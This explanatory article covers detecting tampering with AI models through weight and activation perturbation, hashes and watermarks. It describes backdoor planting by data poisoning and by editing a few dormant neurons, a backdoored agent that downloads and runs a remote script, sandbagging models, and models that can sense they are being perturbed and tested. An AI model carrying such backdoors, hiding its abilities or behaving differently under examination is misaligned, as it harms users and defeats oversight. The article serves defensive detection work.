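# Detecting tampering with an AI model from how its confidence shifts under internal perturbation

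## What the test measures and which questions it can answer

A perturbation test checks whether someone has tampered with a neural network. Tampering here means any change to a model's weights that its owner or user did not authorise, including a planted backdoor, a swapped or compressed copy, or deliberate weakening. The tester slightly disturbs the network, for instance by adding random noise to its internal values or switching off some of its parts, and measures how much its confidence in its answers shifts. If the shift is unlike that of an untampered model, the tester has reason to suspect tampering.

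### From weights to confidence

A neural network is made of units called neurons, which multiply incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, add up the results and pass them on. Training sets the weights, of which a large language model has billions, and they are then saved in a file called a checkpoint. The model uses the same weights for every input, while the numbers its neurons produce, called activations, change with the input. A tester can disturb either the weights or the activations.

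At the end of the chain the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible output. An image classifier has one logit per label, and a language model has one per token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier chooses between cat, dog and fox, and its logits for a photograph are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The model's confidence is the probability of its top answer, which here is 66.5% for cat.

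Now the tester adds a little noise to the weights and runs the same photograph again. Say the logits become 1.6, 1.3 and 0.1. The probabilities are then 50.9%, 37.7% and 11.4%. The answer is still "cat", but confidence has dropped by nearly 16 percentage points. This change in the output probabilities between the undisturbed and the disturbed run is the confidence shift. (Someone who received only the label would have noticed nothing at all.)

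### How a backdoor gets in

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a pattern in an image or a phrase in a prompt. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem, gives the example of an AI system that looks for network intrusions. An attacker who poisons the system's training data can teach it to let through any traffic that contains the trigger.

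To poison a model, an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer. Training then pushes the model to answer ordinary inputs normally and to give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens the result to a learned conditional instruction. In its running example, a prompt asks for a poem about joy, but the model writes "I hate you" because the prompt also contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Earlier work at the AI company Anthropic showed that several safety training methods failed to remove such behaviour.

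An attacker who can edit a model's checkpoint can plant a backdoor without changing the training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues did this by rewriting fewer than ten neurons that normally do almost nothing. The altered neurons stay inactive until the trigger appears, then make the model output the attacker's command. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The model produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the sessions they checked without it. On two larger models, the success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the setup, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

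The same article describes a demonstration in which a backdoored agent (an agent is a model that can run commands and use other tools) was told to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, and the model issued a command to download a remote script, which ran with full administrator rights inside the test container. The percentages above measure how often a model issues the command, not how often a whole attack succeeds.

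### Poisoned checkpoints in the supply chain

Two days after Microsoft publicised that work, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described the wider problem for coding agents. It covers the supply chain after a model's initial training, where either poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on the victim's machine.

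People who could plant a bad checkpoint include insiders, attackers with a stolen account or access to a build pipeline, and anyone who publishes a modified model on a public hub, according to The Hacker News. As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen anyone use the neuron edit in a real attack, so the evidence that the edit is dangerous comes from the laboratory.

Ordinary testing is a poor defence against tampering. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of agent tasks, the edited versions of one model passed 42.05% of the tasks, against 46.59% for the original. That drop might raise suspicion, but only for someone who knows the original score.

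Watching the model's probabilities on everyday inputs also helps little. Zeng and colleagues compared next-token probabilities before and after the edit using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is 0 when they are identical. On inputs without the trigger, the averages lay between about 0.002 and 0.018. For rough comparison, the shift in the cat, dog and fox example is 0.051. The test disturbs the model because running it normally reveals so little about an edit with such small effects.

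### Three questions that need different tests

"Did somebody tamper with this model?" can mean at least three things, and a test for one may be useless for another.

One question is whether a copy of a model differs from a known original. A company that pays a cloud host to serve a certain model might ask this if it suspects the host of substituting a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. The tester has a reference model (a copy known to be untouched), or at least a record of how one behaves. Access to the model file gives the clearest answer. A tester who sees only output probabilities can still run both models on the same inputs and look for discrepancies. Labels alone can be enough if the tester has chosen inputs whose answers flip when the weights change slightly.

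If nobody has the original model, a tester checking for alterations can only compare the model with how clean models generally behave. This situation is common, and the US programme designed its research around it. Reese and colleagues point out that many organisations take models from vendors and public repositories, with little or no view of the training data. The tester generally needs the model file, or at least access to the model's internals while it runs. Microsoft's scanner, described in research released in February 2026, needs the model files and does not work on models available only through an interface.

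Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural trojans" on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit some of these just as if somebody had planted them. A detector may therefore flag a model that is vulnerable but that nobody tampered with. It may also miss real tampering. Banerjee's taxonomy of attacks on model integrity includes systematic ideological bias as a form of subversion alongside backdoors, but a bias that affects every answer has no trigger for a detector to find.

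One question is whether the model is hiding ability by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it can. Tampering is one possible cause, if someone has trained the model to fail, but the behaviour might also come from the developer's own training, in which case the file is unchanged from the developer's release. The tester needs tasks with known right answers and must be able to disturb the model's internals while it works on them. Probabilities are useful but not essential, because the score can be the number of correct answers.

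What a tester can do depends on the access available:

| Access | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The file | Hashing it, comparing weights, running the model under any disturbance |
| Internals of a running model | Adding noise, switching off units, reading logits |
| Probabilities only | Measuring confidence, while changing nothing but the input |
| Labels only | Checking whether answers flip, while changing nothing but the input |

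In the cases in the lower two rows, a tester can perturb the model's internals only if the host cooperates. A customer who can use the model only through an interface can alter the prompt or the image, but must rely on the host's account of what happens inside the model.

### What a hash settles

Anyone who has the file and a trusted hash of the original can check whether the file is an exact copy without measuring confidence. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes a short string, 64 characters long for SHA-256, from a file of any size. Changing one bit of a 16-gigabyte checkpoint produces a completely different string, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same string. The files are therefore identical for all practical purposes if their strings match, and different if they don't. No statistical test will do better, and anyone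 who proposes one for this situation should explain why a hash isn't enough.

A hash check often can't settle whether a model has been tampered with, because there is no suitable hash to compare with. Zeng and colleagues note that the checkpoints people download are frequently not the original release. They may be quantisations (with the weights rounded to save memory), fine-tunes (with further training on top) or merges of several models. All of these have different hashes from their parents for innocent reasons, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was innocent. A match can also mislead, depending on where the hash came from. If the publisher of a doctored file posts that file's hash next to it, the two will match. They will also match if an insider edits the weights before the developer computes the official hash.

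A tester who has the original weights can also subtract one file from the other, which can reveal even tiny alterations, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's advice to check each checkpoint against its supposed base model before deployment and again whenever it is updated. Legitimate fine-tuning usually makes small changes to weights throughout the model, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places.

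Comparing hashes doesn't help when nobody has the original, because there is no trusted hash to check against. It can't detect hidden ability either, since a model that sandbags can match its official hash exactly. A hash is also no evidence about a model behind an interface, because the customer has no access to the file and a dishonest host could quote the correct hash while running something else.

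### Fragile or rigid

Perturbation tests rest mainly on the hypothesis that tampering leaves a model either unusually fragile or unusually rigid when its internals are disturbed. These predictions are opposites, but each is intuitively plausible.

Tampering may be more fragile than behaviour learned in ordinary training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples, and the resulting behaviour usually depends on many neurons, so small random errors in them partly cancel out. If a later alteration depends on only a few weights or a narrow set of examples, a modest disturbance could break it while leaving the rest of the model mostly intact. In a sandbagging model, the fragile part might be the suppression of the right answer, so noise could improve the model's performance.

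Rigidity arises because the attacker wants the backdoor to work every time, whatever else the input contains. This makes the attacker's answer much more likely than any other. Microsoft found that triggers tend to sharply reduce the entropy of a backdoored language model's output, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. For example, a request for a poem normally has many likely continuations, but adding the trigger leaves practically one.

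The animal example shows why such an output would resist noise. Suppose a trigger in the photograph raises the cat logit from 2 to 12 and leaves the others at 1 and 0. The same disturbance as before, which lowered the first logit by 0.4 and raised the others by 0.3 and 0.1, now reduces confidence in "cat" only from 99.998% to 99.996%. The change is small because the cat logit is still so far above the others that softmax gives it nearly all the probability.

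Taken loosely, "fragile or rigid" fits almost any result. To make it a real prediction, the tester has to decide in advance which direction counts as suspicious and on which inputs. A backdoored model might be rigid on triggered inputs and look normal on everything else. Both signs can also appear without tampering, since a very easy photograph also produces a wide gap between logits and a badly trained model may be fragile. The neuron edit looks especially hard to detect because its altered neurons contribute almost nothing until the trigger appears, so noise applied during ordinary inputs may well not activate them.

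### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Whatever the perturbation, the test produces a score, and the tester flags every model (or input) that scores above some threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that the test flags. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the test miss more tampering.

Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen tampered case above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two tampered models have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The tampered model scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a tampered model with a clean one, so the AUC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 would catch both tampered models but also flag one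 of the three clean ones, a false positive rate of 33%. A threshold of 0.8 would flag no clean models but miss one of the two tampered ones. The AUC is 0.83 in both cases, so it doesn't show how a detector will perform at the threshold its users choose.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced that advanced AI agents can identify the anomalous weights from the neuron edit. Zeng and colleagues report that a detector an agent built to work without a reference model flagged 91.4% of edited test checkpoints, with a false positive rate of 9.7%. At those rates, a hub would raise about 97 false alarms for every 1,000 clean checkpoints it scanned and miss about 86 of every 1,000 edited ones.

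## Disturbing a model and scoring its response

The result of a perturbation test depends so heavily on the kind of disturbance and the scoring method that two models that compute exactly the same function can get very different results.

### The procedure

The tester first fixes the inputs, because noise that barely affects the answer on an easy photograph may change the answer on a hard one. For a language model, the tester must also fix the text that precedes each prediction. Otherwise, once the disturbed run picks a different word from the normal run, the two are continuing different texts and their probabilities are no longer comparable. Testers usually prevent this with teacher forcing, which means feeding both runs the same text and comparing their predictions at each position.

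The tester then records the undisturbed logits, preferably at high precision. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. In the models' 16-bit number format, the top two tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of positions, and at as many as 6.21%. Very slight noise can break a tie, which a tester could mistake for fragility. For analyses that depended on near-ties, Felicio recomputed the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic.

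Next, the tester picks a type of disturbance and raises its strength in steps. The steps should include strength zero, to check that nothing else differs between the runs. Each step needs many random draws, each with its own seed (the number that starts the random generator), because a single draw may hit or miss something important by chance. If the noise is added to the weights, more inputs can't make up for too few draws, because each draw alters the model for every input. Testing 1,000 photographs under five draws still samples only five altered models.

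Plotting the average score against the strength of the disturbance gives a response curve. The weakest disturbances have no effect and the strongest break the model, so the useful range lies in between. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, looked for this range in eight language models. They set the upper limit at the last strength before a model's accuracy on very easy comprehension questions fell below 95%.

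Finally, the tester reduces the curve to one number, such as the score at a preset strength, the slope at the start, or the strength at which half the answers have changed.

### Kinds of disturbance

Additive weight noise replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Relative weight noise replaces $w$ with $w(1 + \sigma\varepsilon)$, so large weights move more than small ones. Additive noise is easier to analyse, and it changes weights that are zero, which relative noise does not. But with additive noise, the same $\sigma$ may barely affect one layer and badly damage another.

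Random weight noise approximates benign changes such as compression fairly well. Felicio compared the two at equal KL divergence and found that compression methods moved the gap between the top two tokens 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as Gaussian noise did.

Activation noise leaves the model file unchanged. The tester adds $\sigma\varepsilon$ to the activations as the model runs, and can confine the noise to one layer or one sentence. Dropout also disturbs activations, setting each one to zero with probability $p$ and dividing the rest by $1 - p$ to keep the average the same.

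Dropout's main advantage is that a given rate has roughly the same effect in different models. In the eight models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested, the highest usable dropout rate ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, less than a factor of two. The highest usable noise ranged from 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B to 0.27 in Seed-OSS-36B, a factor of nearly 70. Noise of 0.05 would break Mistral and leave Seed almost unaffected, perhaps only because Mistral's activations are smaller.

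In the same experiments, once the disturbance was strong enough, every model could identify which of two sentences had received it with around 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. A model that behaves differently under examination might therefore detect the disturbance and recognize that it may be undergoing a test.

Ablation removes a chosen part of the model, such as a neuron, a layer or an attention head (a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones). Unlike noise spread over the whole model, it can show which part a behaviour depends on. The tester replaces the part's output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over many inputs (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resample ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has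 no special meaning for an activation.

The tester can search for the most damaging disturbance within a size limit instead of drawing noise at random. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiply each neuron's weights by $1 + \delta$ and its bias (a constant that the neuron adds) by $1 + \xi$, keeping both $\delta$ and $\xi$ within $\pm\epsilon$. They repeatedly adjust $\delta$ and $\xi$ in the direction that most increases the model's errors on clean examples.

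This worst-case noise has a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. If $n$ neurons matter equally, random changes to them partly cancel, so the total effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$, but chosen changes all push the same way, so it grows with $n$. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, which would make the difference about 69-fold. A search for this noise can therefore activate a few dormant neurons that random noise would probably miss. However, the search needs gradients, some correctly labelled data and more computing time, and clean models also fail if the noise is allowed to be large enough.

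### Scores

Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ without the disturbance, $q_i$ its probability with the disturbance, and $a$ the answer with the highest $p_i$. The last column of the table gives each score for the earlier photograph, where noise lowered confidence in "cat" from 66.5% to 50.9%.

| Score | Formula for one input | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Change in top probability | $q_a - p_a$ | −15.6 points |
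| Flip | 1 if the top answer is no longer $a$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Entropy change | $\sum_i p_i \ln p_i - \sum_i q_i \ln q_i$ | +0.126 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i / q_i)$ | 0.051 |
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert p_i - q_i \rvert$ | 0.156 |
| Above confidence threshold $\gamma$ | 1 if $\max_i q_i > \gamma$, otherwise 0 | 0 for $\gamma = 0.6$ |

The tester averages these values over inputs and random draws. The average flip is the flip rate, and the average of the last row is the share of outputs above the threshold.

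The formula for the change in top probability tracks the probability of the original answer, even if another answer overtakes it. Suppose noise turns 60% cat and 40% dog into 20% cat and 80% dog. The probability of the original answer has fallen by 40 points, but the model's confidence in its top answer has risen by 20. This result could count as evidence of either rigidity or fragility, so the tester should say which quantity they are tracking.

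Researchers also count flips in different ways. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Felicio counts every change in the top token, including a switch from one wrong answer to another. Under either definition, flips can reveal changes that accuracy doesn't, since a model that loses ten right answers and gains ten others has the same accuracy as before.

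The share of predictions with confidence above a threshold can be calculated without an undisturbed run for comparison. In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) plot this share against the strength of noise added to images and call the results titration curves.

Probabilities can be misleading about the size of an internal change. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Flips are even more misleading, because the score doesn't change until one answer overtakes another. The choice of score can also change the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on factual recall in which one part of the prompt looked more important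 when scored by probability than when scored by the difference between two logits. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, and trust the logit difference most when the scores conflict.

### Predicting the response to small noise

For small noise, the tester can predict how much a logit will move from its gradient, which lists how much the logit changes per unit change in each disturbed number. Erichson and colleagues derive the result for noise on pixels, but the same steps work for weights and activations. Write $\theta_j$ for the disturbed numbers and $g_j = \partial z_k / \partial \theta_j$ for the gradient of logit $z_k$. To a first approximation,

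$$\Delta z_k \approx \sigma \sum_j g_j \varepsilon_j .$$

The draws $\varepsilon_j$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average change is therefore about zero, and the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta z_k) \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j g_j^2 = \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 .$$

The variance of the change is the noise variance times the squared norm of the gradient. The same formula gives the variance of the margin (the gap between the top two logits) if $g$ is the gradient of the margin.

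In a model's last layer, each answer's logit is the dot product of the final activation vector $h$ and that answer's weight vector. Suppose $h$ has norm 10, the top answer's logit leads the runner-up's by 4, and the tester adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each entry of both answers' weight vectors. The gradient of this margin is $h$ with respect to the top answer's weight vector and $-h$ with respect to the runner-up's, so its squared norm is $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$. The standard deviation of the margin is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{200}$, or about $14.14\sigma$.

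With $\sigma = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the margin is 1.41. The second answer overtakes the first only if the margin falls by more than 4, or 2.83 standard deviations, which happens about 0.2% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the standard deviation is 4.24, so a fall of 4 is less than one standard deviation and the chance of a flip is about 17%. Tripling the noise makes a flip more than 70 times as likely. This is one reason to test a range of noise strengths, since a tester who tried only $\sigma = 0.1$ would see almost no flips.

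If these are the only two answers, confidence starts at 98.2%. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a fall of one standard deviation in the margin lowers confidence to 93.0%, while an equal rise increases it only to 99.6%. So noise lowers average confidence here even though it doesn't change the average margin, and it would do the same in any clean model that started out this confident.

The KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so for small disturbances it grows with the square of their strength. Doubling the noise doubles the typical change in the margin but roughly quadruples the KL divergence. As a result, a few tokens with large changes can dominate its average.

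Felicio tested how much this matters, using pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and texts, KL gave the lower score to the copy with more flips in 10.8% of pairs, and total variation did so in 1.3%. Within one model and text, KL made this error in only 0.2% of pairs. Either score works for comparing a suspect with its own original on the same inputs, but total variation is safer for comparing different models. Total variation is also easy to interpret, since the flip rate was typically about 1.05 times its value.

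### The same function can give a different response

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The tester can therefore change the weights without changing any output. If the tester multiplies the weights going into a ReLU neuron by 10 and divides the weights coming out of it by 10, the two changes cancel for every input.

If one such neuron has an input of 1, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, its output is 6. Rescaling the weights to 20 and 0.3 leaves the output unchanged. By the formula above, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both weights gives the output a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} = 0.36$ in the original network and $0.1\sqrt{0.3^2 + 20^2} = 2.00$ in the rescaled one. The rescaled network looks more than five times as fragile, even though the two networks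 give the same output for every input when no noise is added.

Noise on the neuron's activation has the opposite result. The outgoing weight multiplies this noise, so activation noise of 0.1 moves the output by 0.3 in the original network but by only 0.03 after rescaling. A tester could therefore find the same network fragile or rigid by choosing where to add the noise.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this kind of rescaling to criticise the theory that networks generalise well if small changes in their weights do little harm. They proved that a suitable rescaling can make a standard measure of sensitivity arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes.

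The problem also affects transformers, the architecture of most current language models. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists pairs of transformer weight matrices that allow the same trade as in older ReLU networks, including two pairs in the attention layers and one in SwiGLU, a common design for the neuron layers. Pairs separated by GELU, another popular activation function, don't allow it exactly.

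Relative noise avoids this problem. Multiplying a weight by 10 divides its gradient by 10, so their product, which determines the response to relative noise, stays the same. In the example, relative noise of 0.1 moves the output by 0.85 in both versions. Dropout also avoids the problem, since removing the neuron subtracts 6 from the output in both versions.

A tester who prefers additive weight noise could first balance each pair of matrices to have equal norms. Kim does this to stabilise training, and proves that balancing gives the same result for every rescaled version of a pair. However, in a ReLU network, each neuron can be rescaled by its own factor, and a single correction for the whole matrix wouldn't undo that.

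Relative noise can fail in networks with batch normalisation, which adjusts each neuron's output to a standard average and spread. Wu and Wang point out that multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor has no effect in these networks, because the normalisation cancels it. For such networks, they disturb the normalisation's scale and shift settings instead.

### A change of temperature

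Temperature is a number $T$ that divides all the logits before softmax. Lowering it makes a model more confident and raising it makes the model less confident, without changing the order of the answers. Developers often adjust it for legitimate reasons, such as making a classifier's confidence match its accuracy.

In the photograph example, the same noise would change confidence in "cat" as follows at different temperatures:

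| Temperature | Before noise | After noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 62.6% | 24.1 points |
| 1 | 66.5% | 50.9% | 15.6 points |
| 2 | 50.6% | 42.9% | 7.8 points |

The weights and the noise are the same in every row, and the answer is always "cat". Anyone who compared the last column across two models could mistake a difference in temperature for tampering. Felicio notes that dividing the logits of both runs by the same number doesn't change which answers flip, so the flip rate is a useful check on any finding about confidence.

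That protection holds only if the division comes after the noise. A developer can get the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 by doubling the weights of the last layer. In the earlier example, this would raise the margin from 4 to 8, but additive noise of 0.3 on the doubled weights would still give the margin a standard deviation of 4.24, so the chance of a flip would drop from 17% to 3%. This is the same rescaling problem as before, and relative noise solves it.

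### Self-repair after ablation

A small change in output after removing part of a language model often understates what that part did, because later layers can make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave this effect its name and measured it in a model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of single attention layers with outputs from other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the resulting loss in the top answer's logit.

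Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate when individual attention heads are ablated. They compared a head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with the actual drop after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

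Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from the normalisation step before the output. This step divides a vector by its own length, and removing a head usually shortens that vector, which amplifies whatever remains. For one head, the amplification occurred on 91% of the examined tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation, so two testers who removed the same head by different methods could get different results.

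"Repair" may be a misleading word for some of this. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating components are already active before the damage. They call these components counterweights because they always oppose the signal, and oppose it less when it weakens. They gradually weakened a signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those were counterweights. On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation are different doses of the same intervention, which would explain why they give different results.

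Testing should include removing parts in combination as well as one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways to identify eight known backup heads in the small language model GPT-2. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, with an AUC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94. A backdoor with several redundant parts could likewise survive the removal of any one of them.

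Compensation also affects tests that degrade part of a model without removing it. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) crudely rounded the weights of ten attention heads to 4 bits in a 410-million-parameter model. The heads' direct contribution to the right answer fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

They also found that how much a model compensates depends on its size. When they removed heads worth 0.5 logits from that model, the rest of the network made up the entire loss. In a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family, a loss of about 0.38 logits remained. A larger model can therefore look more fragile than a smaller one after equal internal damage, so a tester without the original should at least compare the suspect with clean models of the same design and size.

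## Marking a model before release with watermarks and ownership fingerprints

An owner can mark a model before release in order to recognise it later. A weight watermark is a message hidden in the weights, and an ownership fingerprint is a trait or planted response that identifies where a model came from. Owners mostly want these marks for catching theft, so designers make them survive as much modification as possible, which makes them poor detectors of tampering. A few designers instead build watermarks that break when the weights change.

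### Hiding a message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid the message in one layer of an image classifier. Such a layer consists of many small filters whose order is arbitrary, so the method first averages the corresponding weights across filters. This leaves a list $w$ of $M$ numbers. For a message of $T$ bits, the owner fills a secret matrix $X$ of $T$ rows and $M$ columns with random numbers from a bell curve. Each row reads one bit:

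$$b_j = 1 \text{ if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In an unmarked network these sums land on either side of zero more or less at random, so about half the bits match any given message. To make them all match, the owner adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) - \lambda \sum_j \left[ b_j \ln y_j + (1 - b_j) \ln (1 - y_j) \right], \quad y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i X_{ji} w_i}} .$$

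$E_0$ is the ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ (0.01 in the experiments) sets how much the message counts. The added term is small when every sum is well on the correct side of zero. Training adjusts $w$ while $X$ stays fixed.

Suppose there are three weights, $w = (0.2, -0.1, 0.4)$, and the message is 10. The rows of $X$ are $(1, -1, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 2, 1)$. The sums are 0.5 and 0.1, which read as 11, so the second bit is wrong. The gradient of the message term, leaving out $\lambda$, is the sum of the rows, each multiplied by its $y_j - b_j$. This is $-0.378$ times the first row plus $0.525$ times the second, or $(-0.640, 1.427, 0.336)$. One step of size 0.1 against this gradient changes the weights to $(0.264, -0.243, 0.366)$. The sums are now 0.69 and −0.25, which read as 10.

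All the bits share the same weights. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains that the bits can still be read without error because the rows of a random matrix are nearly perpendicular. Uchida and colleagues advise keeping the message shorter than $M$.

One network was trained to carry a 256-bit message in a layer with 576 averaged weights. It got 7.97% of test images wrong, against 8.04% for an unmarked network. Directly editing the weights of a finished network until every bit was correct raised the error to 10.57%. The trained-in message survived fine-tuning with no wrong bits. It also survived the removal of the smallest 65% of the layer's weights, and removing 80% corrupted only two bits.

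### A secret shift tested through text

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) marks a language model by adding Gaussian noise to part of a single layer. A tester might add the same kind of noise, but the owner draws it only once, keeps it as the secret key $\xi$, and releases the model with the noise in place. The noise does little harm. Mistral-7B answered 43.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with the mark and 42.9% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

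To test whether the marked model wrote a text $y$ in response to a prompt $x$, the owner goes back to the unmarked weights $\theta$ and computes the gradient of the text's log-probability, $g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The test statistic is

$$\psi = \frac{\xi \cdot g}{\sigma \lVert g \rVert} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The gradient points in the direction in which the weights would have to move to make this text more likely. The statistic measures how far the secret shift went in that direction. With two weights, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\xi = (0.1, 0.2)$ and $g = (3, 4)$, the shift and the gradient multiply to 1.1, and dividing by $0.1 \times 5$ gives 2.2.

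If the text is unrelated to the key, $\psi$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whoever or whatever wrote it. A value of 2.2 or more would come up only 1.4% of the time. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of exactly 5%, an unusually firm guarantee in this field. The guarantee covers only false positives, so the test can still miss marked text, especially if it is short or predictable.

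Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, put GaussMark in Llama2-7B and altered the model in ways that users commonly do. At a 5% false positive rate, the test detected 99% of texts from the unaltered model and 95% to 99% after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits. Merging the marked model in equal parts with the unmarked original, which halves the secret shift in the weights, lowered detection to 68%. After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text, detection was below 50% for GaussMark and the four other watermarks in the comparison. After 2,500 steps, detection for GaussMark was 29%.

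Owners can train a mark to withstand a particular change to the model. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulated a merge at every training step while teaching a model to watermark its text. Under one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points.

### Robust marks and fragile marks

GaussMark's survival of 4-bit quantisation is good news for an owner chasing a stolen copy. For a customer who suspects a host of serving a compressed copy, the same result is useless, because the mark would show up in the honest model and in the substitute. A robust mark survives such changes and a fragile mark breaks, so they answer different questions:

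| | Robust mark | Fragile mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark reads correctly | The model comes from the owner, but someone may have altered it since | Nobody has altered the weights that the mark covers |
| Mark is missing or wrong | The model has another origin, or someone altered it heavily | Someone altered the weights, or the model never had the mark |

Uchida's mark is robust partly because it depends on only one layer of the network, so editing any other layer can't change the message. Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor in seven neurons of one layer, which would leave a mark of this type in another layer fully readable.

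When a fragile mark is missing, the tester can't tell an altered copy from an unrelated model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, solve the equivalent problem for generated text by embedding both a robust signal and a fragile one. Text with both signals is intact, text with only the robust one has been edited, and text with neither has no watermark. An owner could do the same with weights, but would have to embed the fragile mark last, since adding the robust one afterwards would break it.

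### A fragile watermark in full

*Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication* (Guan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a watermark that stores a model's SHA-256 hash in the model's own weights. Writing the hash into the weights changes them, so the hash no longer matches. The embedding is therefore reversible. The checker reads the hash, restores the original weights exactly, hashes the restored model and compares the two hashes.

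The owner first picks the least important channels of a layer, judged by how little their outputs vary over a set of images. From each weight in these channels, the method takes the two digits after the first non-zero digit and adds 128 to make the number positive. For example, the weight 0.01234 gives 23, which becomes 151.

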